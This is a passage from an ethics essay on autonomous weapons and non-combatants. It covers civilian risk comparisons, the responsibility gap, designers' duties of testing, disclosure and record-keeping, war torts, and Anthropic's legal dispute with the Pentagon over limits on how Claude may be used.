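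Non-combatants can die as the machine's targets or without being targeted. The machine may target a farmer because it mistakes him for a fighter, or a wounded soldier because it fails to recognise him as hors de combat. The argument from dignity fits these cases well. No person checked whether the farmer was a farmer, and someone who had might have seen the mistake. But this complaint depends on the machine being wrong, so fewer farmers will have it if the machine makes fewer such mistakes than soldiers do.

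Nagel's principle covers what we do to people intentionally, so it doesn't cover a woman who dies because she lives beside a munitions store, since nobody aimed at her. A human commander who approves the strike considers her only as part of an estimate of perhaps 4.6 deaths. She can no more appeal to him than to a machine that applies a limit he set that morning, and she could not have appealed to the pilot, who never saw her.

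The argument about cold killing applies to a civilian killed by a lawful machine, because a limit on civilian deaths is the kind of routine Renic and Schwarz fear. She also has a claim that someone be able to justify her death to her family. A commander can do that for a machine's strike if he weighed the risk to her street beforehand, but not if he released the weapon over a wide area without knowing the street was there.

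*War criminality* (2022), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, supports a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, as opposed to military vehicles. The ban fits the moral arguments, but it does little to protect the woman next door, because the machine may still destroy a tank outside her house. Her protection depends on the estimate of harm, the limit and the time allowed for the search. For her, the most important moral question is how often the machine kills people like her.

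### Would she pay for a human decision?

Suppose an army is going to fight in a district of 10,000 civilians. If it sends soldiers, 30 civilians will die, and if it sends machines, 20 will. Before the fighting starts, each resident's risk of death is 0.3 per cent with soldiers and 0.2 per cent with machines. To prefer the soldiers, a resident would have to accept one and a half times the risk in return for having a human decide.

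Some people might accept this bargain. A man whose brother is in the militia may fear that the machine will target him because of his brother, and may want someone he can shout to. It looks like a bad bargain for most residents, because they would be giving something up for a decision that is mainly about somebody else.

Defenders of drones have made a similar argument about real people. Brian Williams, whom Sparrow discusses, claimed that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to attacks by the Pakistani army, which did more damage. Sparrow answers that such consent is worth little, because the civilians are in effect told to let robots risk their lives or be threatened with soldiers instead. He thinks any force the argument has comes from the lower number of deaths.

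He is right that the residents' preference does not authorise the attack, since an attacker with no right to be there does not gain one by offering a choice of weapons. But that doesn't justify choosing the option they fear more. If using the machine lowers every resident's risk from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, the army can also justify the choice to each of them separately, without relying on the total. A record of claims requires that kind of justification.

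This works only if the machine lowers everybody's risk. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 are rescue workers, who move like fighters, and the machine's 20 victims include five of them. Their risk is then 1 per cent, more than three times what it would be with soldiers who endangered everyone equally. Everyone else's risk falls to about 0.16 per cent. The machine still saves ten lives, but the rescue workers could reasonably object to it.

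### What the public thinks

Sparrow's appeal to convention depends on what people feel. He cites a survey that found high levels of hostility to letting robots kill people. But survey experiments, which give different people different versions of a question, suggest that this hostility is less fixed than his argument requires.

Michael Horowitz ran two such experiments with Americans for *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). Respondents became more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. If sending a robot expressed contempt for human life the way mutilating a corpse does, it would be odd for the contempt to fade when the robot is useful. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found in a 2018 experiment that people who had seen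 a greater number of frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Their opposition could still be justified, but a social convention shaped partly by films is a fragile basis for a treaty.

In *Political accountability and autonomous weapons* (2015), James Igoe Walsh studied whom people blame for bad outcomes such as failed missions and civilian deaths. His respondents still held political and military leaders responsible when the weapon was autonomous, and they also blamed the people who had designed and programmed it. At least in this experiment, people did not see the machine as a killer in its own right, which is how the strongest version of Sparrow's argument must see it.

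None of these studies measured whether people would accept more civilian deaths to keep a human in control. Most also surveyed Americans, who are poorly placed to answer that question because their country is far more likely to use autonomous weapons than to be attacked with them. Horowitz's respondents supported the weapons more when their own soldiers would benefit. A resident of the district with 10,000 civilians might care less about who controls the weapon than about whether her chance of being killed is 20 in 10,000 or 30 in 10,000.

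## What designers owe to non-combatants

Engineers, their managers and the officials who write the specifications may never visit the districts where machines fight, but their decisions partly determine civilians' chances of dying there. They shift danger from one group of people to another each time they decide what confidence threshold a classifier must meet, how much weight to give a civilian death, how high an operator may set a casualty limit, or whose records to train the software on.

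In the town of 1,000 adults, 20 are fighters. If the army attacks everyone the classifier flags, the looser setting exposes 18 fighters and 49 civilians to attack, while the stricter setting exposes 14 fighters and nine civilians. If each of the four additional fighters who escape under the stricter setting goes on to kill one soldier, the looser setting saves four soldiers by exposing 40 more civilians to attack. An engineer who ships the looser setting as the default makes that trade unless someone later changes the setting.

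### Are these duties for states alone?

On one view, designers owe civilians nothing beyond obeying the law and keeping their contracts. Humanitarian law puts its duties on the parties to a conflict and on the people who plan or decide upon attacks. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use, but places no such duty on the manufacturer. The commander also knows the target and time of the attack, while the engineer finished work months earlier in another country. And if every supplier built its own moral code into its products, an officer might have to work with a missile, a map and guidance software that were each restricted by different rules.

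These are good reasons to leave the decision to attack with commanders, but designers may still have duties of their own, because one person's duty seldom cancels another's. A driver's duty to watch the road doesn't excuse the manufacturer from making brakes that work. A commander cannot correct a bias in training data that nobody told him about. In *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, remarks to a Red Cross conference, Conroy (2024) holds that commanders must know enough about how and why a weapon works to take responsibility for it. Commanders can learn this only from what the weapon's makers tell them or let them test.

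Courts have held suppliers criminally liable in extreme cases. In 1946 a British military court condemned to death two executives of a German firm that had supplied poison gas to concentration camps, knowing its purpose. That precedent doesn't cover an engineer whose honest mistake kills a family. Conroy writes that the companies supplying data and communications for autonomous weapons, including Palantir, Google and Amazon, are largely unregulated in this role, and notes that the European Union's AI Act does not apply to military use. Most designers' duties to non-combatants are therefore moral, unless a state writes them into a contract.

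### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow thinks that a sufficiently autonomous weapon would leave nobody to blame. In *Killer Robots* (2007) he imagines an aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine had a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. He considers three candidates for the blame:

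- The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong people, in which case the army accepted the risk. And if the machine really chooses for itself, they could not predict its choice. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- The commander sent the machine out but did not choose the victims. The more the machine decides, the less fair it is to punish him.
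- The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it in any meaningful sense.

Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone whom we can fairly hold responsible for each death, and that using the weapon is wrong if there is nobody. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had already called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap" in 2004, writing about machines that learn.

Sparrow's argument depends on a machine, which he compares to a child soldier, that is autonomous enough to excuse the people behind it but not enough to be blamed itself. The comparison doesn't fit a missile that attacks whatever matches a radar signature, or a program that ranks people by their phone records. When one of these systems contributes to the wrong person's death, investigators can ask who wrote the target profile and who chose the threshold.

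In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich disputes the step about the commander. He argues that the gap appears only if commanders have no control over whether the weapon inflicts harm. He thinks they do have it, much as an officer controls what a platoon brings about without choosing every shot, because the harm can follow only if the commander gives the order. This seems right, but control isn't enough for responsibility, since a person can control something and still have an excuse. If the makers knew that the weapon often mistakes ambulances for troop carriers and didn't tell the commander, they would deserve most of the blame for the patients it killed, even though she controlled the launch.

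The unpredictability of an autonomous weapon is a poor excuse for its makers. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) draw on the common law of negligence, under which a defendant needs to have foreseen only the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. They treat an AI agent's unpredictability as part of the foreseeable risk, and they count autonomous weapons as agents. A company that sells a learning weapon can predict that the weapon will misidentify some civilians, even though it cannot predict which ones. The cases cited in the paper come from ordinary life and commerce, so a court might not extend them to a battlefield, but the moral argument would still apply.

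The rest of the responsibility gap comes from the number of people involved. Suppose one team labels police officers as fighters, a second sets a loose threshold, a third leaves the score off the screen, and a military officer approves the name in 20 seconds. Each can say that the others should have caught the mistake. An employer can reduce this problem by requiring a named person to sign for each decision.

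### How much risk may a weapon impose?

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think that Sparrow asks the wrong question. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), they compare weapons with other engineered products. Engineers design a bridge to a tolerance, such as withstanding any wind likely to occur in 200 years. The builder is to blame if the bridge falls in a weaker wind, but perhaps nobody is if it falls in a stronger one, provided that the tolerance was fair to the people who had to use the bridge. Simpson and Müller conclude that some deaths are acceptable even though nobody is to blame for them, and that the moral question is whether the risk was fairly distributed.

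An armed robot takes risk away from the soldiers who would otherwise have fought. Simpson and Müller argue that this is permissible if non-combatants face no more risk than they would from an all-human force. They believe some robots will meet this standard and conclude that public authorities have a responsibility to regulate how companies design and make them.

Suppose an army wants to clear a town that holds 20,000 non-combatants, and can send soldiers or one of two machines.

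| Force | Non-combatant deaths | Soldiers' deaths | Risk to each non-combatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 40 | 50 | 0.20% |
| Machine A | 36 | 0 | 0.18% |
| Machine B | 44 | 0 | 0.22% |

Machine A passes, but machine B fails because four more people who never agreed to fight would die, even though total deaths would fall from 90 to 44. This standard is stricter than Luban's limit of one for the risk transfer ratio, which machine B would meet with a ratio of only 4/50, or 0.08. Someone who cares only about total deaths will find the standard perverse, while someone who thinks soldiers have taken on a risk that civilians have not will find it about right.

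The example also shows that the standard is incomplete. Suppose a better camera would reduce machine A's toll to 12 at a modest cost. Without the camera, the machine still does better than soldiers, but 24 people would die to save a little money. A designer should therefore treat the soldiers' record as the worst she may accept.

The comparison also has to cover the whole campaign, which the designer doesn't control. If the army sends machine A into the town twice where it would have sent soldiers once, 72 non-combatants die instead of 40.

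It would also be hard to verify that machine A is better. Chance alone would typically move either toll by about six, so nobody could tell from one battle whether the difference between 36 and 40 deaths was due to the method. Each method would have to clear about 19 such towns before anyone could distinguish the difference from chance. A designer who wants to claim that her weapon meets the standard needs a much wider margin than four deaths.

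### Before delivery

If a weapon cannot meet the standard in the use its buyers intend, its designers should not build it for that use, because they would be imposing a risk that nobody could justify to the people who bear it. They may still build prototypes, since nobody can tell what a weapon can do until somebody has built one, and the first version of nearly everything fails. Building a prototype is different from delivering a weapon, and Arkin's simulated drone endangered nobody. The duty applies at the point where a failed test should stop a sale, and a measure of readiness like the one DARPA wants would help to locate that point. Conroy thinks the easiest improvement is to reinforce the legal reviews that states must already conduct under Article 36, and she would add requirements for industry.

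Designers have a second duty to test the system on the kinds of people who will be exposed to it, because average accuracy can hide a high error rate in one group. These tests need large samples. If testers try a classifier on 50 rescue workers and it flags none, the true error rate could still be about 6 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.5 per cent, they would need to test about 600 rescue workers without an error.

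A test set of real people in a city that an army may attack is a surveillance file, which the army could use to choose targets. The people in it will not have consented. Designers could instead recruit volunteers who do the same jobs in similar places, as drug companies recruit patients, and keep the data away from intelligence staff, though the results would fit the real city less closely. If nobody can run even this kind of test, that is a reason to limit the system to decisions about equipment, not people.

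Designers should also state the limits they know of. American law can encourage this by making a military contractor's protection from liability depend partly on disclosure. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine who drowned in a helicopter sued its manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the water. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers known to the contractor but not to the government.

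A warning can protect the supplier better than it protects civilians. On Sparrow's argument, a programmer who discloses the risk passes responsibility to the army. A company could list every weakness in a 900-page manual and leave an officer to find the relevant line under pressure. Conroy warns against believing the defence industry's marketing about precision, and an officer who believes it may never open the manual. Known limits therefore belong in the software. If engineers tested a classifier only in daylight, it should either withhold its label at night or show beside the label that it hasn't been tested in those conditions. Public disclosure is harder to defend, since an enemy could exploit a list of weaknesses, but independent inspectors could read the list in confidence.

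### Palantir and the doubtful record

Software that combines intelligence from many sources may hold signs that a record is wrong. Some officers reportedly relied on Maven to find such signs before the strike on the school in Minab. Hindustan Times, citing Bloomberg, reports Palantir's position that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The company then reportedly built tools to look for such deficiencies.

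It is sensible to be cautious about treating those tools as an admission of earlier negligence, since Palantir may simply have built what its customer asked for. American courts are also cautious about such evidence. They generally don't allow a plaintiff to use a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, partly because companies would otherwise have a reason to leave hazards in place. But the tools do show that checks of this kind were technically possible within months, which makes it harder to argue that nobody could reasonably have asked for them.

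Palantir's strongest defence is that the military owns the database and employs the analysts, so a contractor who corrected intelligence on its own authority would be doing a job nobody had given it. But flagging a doubtful record is different from correcting it. A bank's software can flag an unusual payment and leave the decision to the customer. Similarly, Maven's designers would not have to decide what a building is. They could show the date on which someone last confirmed it as a target, if the record contains one, and mark any target with no recent confirmation.

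Flags also create risks. If 400 of 1,000 targets carry a warning, officers in a hurry will learn to click through them, and they may take the other 600 as approved. Designers who have a duty to flag targets must therefore also make clear what the software does not check. Palantir's disclaimer would meet part of that duty if it had reached the software's users. Some of them reportedly believed the opposite, and a designer who learns of such a misunderstanding has a reason to change the screen, regardless of the contract's terms.

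### Records and compensation

An army can correct its estimates only if it learns whom it killed, and a family can get an explanation only if someone kept the reasons for the strike. Designers can make a system store the label and its source, the probability, the forecast of civilian deaths, the limit in force, the software version and who approved the attack. Blycha and colleagues point out that existing technical protocols can establish that an AI agent had permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it. A useful record has to link that permission to whoever is legally responsible.

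Investigators still have to visit the site or talk to survivors to count the dead, but a log lets them compare what they find with the forecast. Armies have reasons to resist keeping these records, which would reveal intelligence methods and could become evidence against the officers who kept them. The records could also harm civilians if someone later used them to trace the movements of families near old targets. Sealing the records and letting an outside investigator open them after a reported death would address some of these concerns, but only the state can appoint that investigator.

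The supplier may have no records. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, cannot see what the Pentagon asks its models or read the risk scores that a monitoring tool records. Its duty can only be to build recording tools and insist that its customer use them.

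Records would also support compensation. Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, proposed "war torts" in a 2016 article of that name. If an autonomous weapon sank a cruise ship and nobody had acted intentionally or recklessly, there would be no war criminal to convict. Crootof wants the state that used the weapon to be liable for serious violations of humanitarian law like this one. The precedent is modern tort law, which courts developed in response to industrial accidents. In a second article, in 2022, she extended the idea to lawful attacks that harm civilians, with or without autonomous weapons. Under that proposal, if a lawful attack on a munitions store killed a person next door, her family could claim compensation.

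One objection to compensation is that it turns killing into a purchase. Whether it does depends partly on the amount. Suppose the state must pay for every non-combatant whom machine A kills, and the better camera, which would save 24 lives, costs $3 million. At $50,000 a death, the camera would save the state only $1.2 million in compensation, less than it costs. At $200,000 a death, it would save $4.8 million, so the state would save money by buying it. Low compensation could work as a licence to kill, so compensation has to add to the other duties, not replace them. The practical obstacle is larger, since states would have to accept liability to people in enemy territory.

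Crootof's scheme makes states pay, though a state could pass part of the cost to suppliers through its contracts. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, would deter people from using AI agents unless they had a practical way to manage and insure the risk. That might be a drawback in an office, but it seems a reasonable result for a weapon that nobody will insure.

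### Refusing a use

A designer who believes a product is unfit for some use can forbid that use in the contract. Anthropic did so, and its dispute with the US Defense Department has produced two conflicting court rulings.

The facts about the terms come mainly from the California court. By January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon's suppliers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The previous autumn, the department had asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not conduct autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier. The Pentagon has said that it does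 not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, so the dispute was mostly about who decides how Claude may be used.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in early March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation in August as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, though she accepted that the department may choose any supplier it likes. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but ruling that the law depends "on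 what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not announced a decision, and Morse thought a rehearing was likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s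 Case Next?*).

The two rulings describe Anthropic's control over its models differently. Judge Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and that the limits on use were purely contractual. The appeals court's majority stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and might design it to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considers authorised. Both can be true, because Anthropic can train restrictions into its next model even if it cannot change one it has already delivered.

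The government's case rests on democratic authority. Todd Blanche, speaking as attorney general, said that military authority and operational control belong to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Voters cannot remove a company's chief executive as they can a president. The law already forbids attacks on civilians, so a company's own list of forbidden uses restricts only what elected authorities have decided to allow. The government's case is also practical, since a Pentagon official testified that Anthropic had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may decline the government's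 business but objects to a vendor that keeps control over lawful uses.

The practical argument is good, because soldiers who have to telephone a supplier during an attack may die waiting, and so may the civilians they are protecting. The argument from democracy is weaker where it concerns non-combatants, since a family in Minab has no vote in an American election. The family has no say in Anthropic's decisions either, so this doesn't give the company authority. But it does mean that a lawful election cannot settle whether the risk to that family is fair, and an election cannot settle whether a model is accurate enough either. If engineers have good evidence that their software cannot reliably recognise civilians, permission to use it does not make it more accurate. The department can reply that it tests each model itself before deployment and should not have to take a supplier's word, in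 which case the two sides should compare their evidence.

The duty to non-combatants supports refusing to supply a system for a use in which it would fail them, and saying so before the contract begins. It gives much less support to a supplier's veto over individual operations, because the commander usually knows more about them. It also gives a state reason not to punish suppliers who refuse openly, since punishment may lead the next supplier with doubts to keep quiet.

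A designer's refusal does not protect non-combatants if a worse product takes its place. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns. Yet OpenAI published principles in July stating that its contracts with the department allow no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If several leading companies keep such a limit, a buyer will find it harder to get a product without one, though the companies' wording may allow different uses in practice.

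Such limits do not restrict most current military uses. Claude's reported use in Maven apparently broke neither of Anthropic's conditions, because people approved the targets, as they did in Gaza and Minab. A company that keeps its model out of autonomous weapons still owes civilians the tests, warnings and records for every system in which a person makes the final decision.
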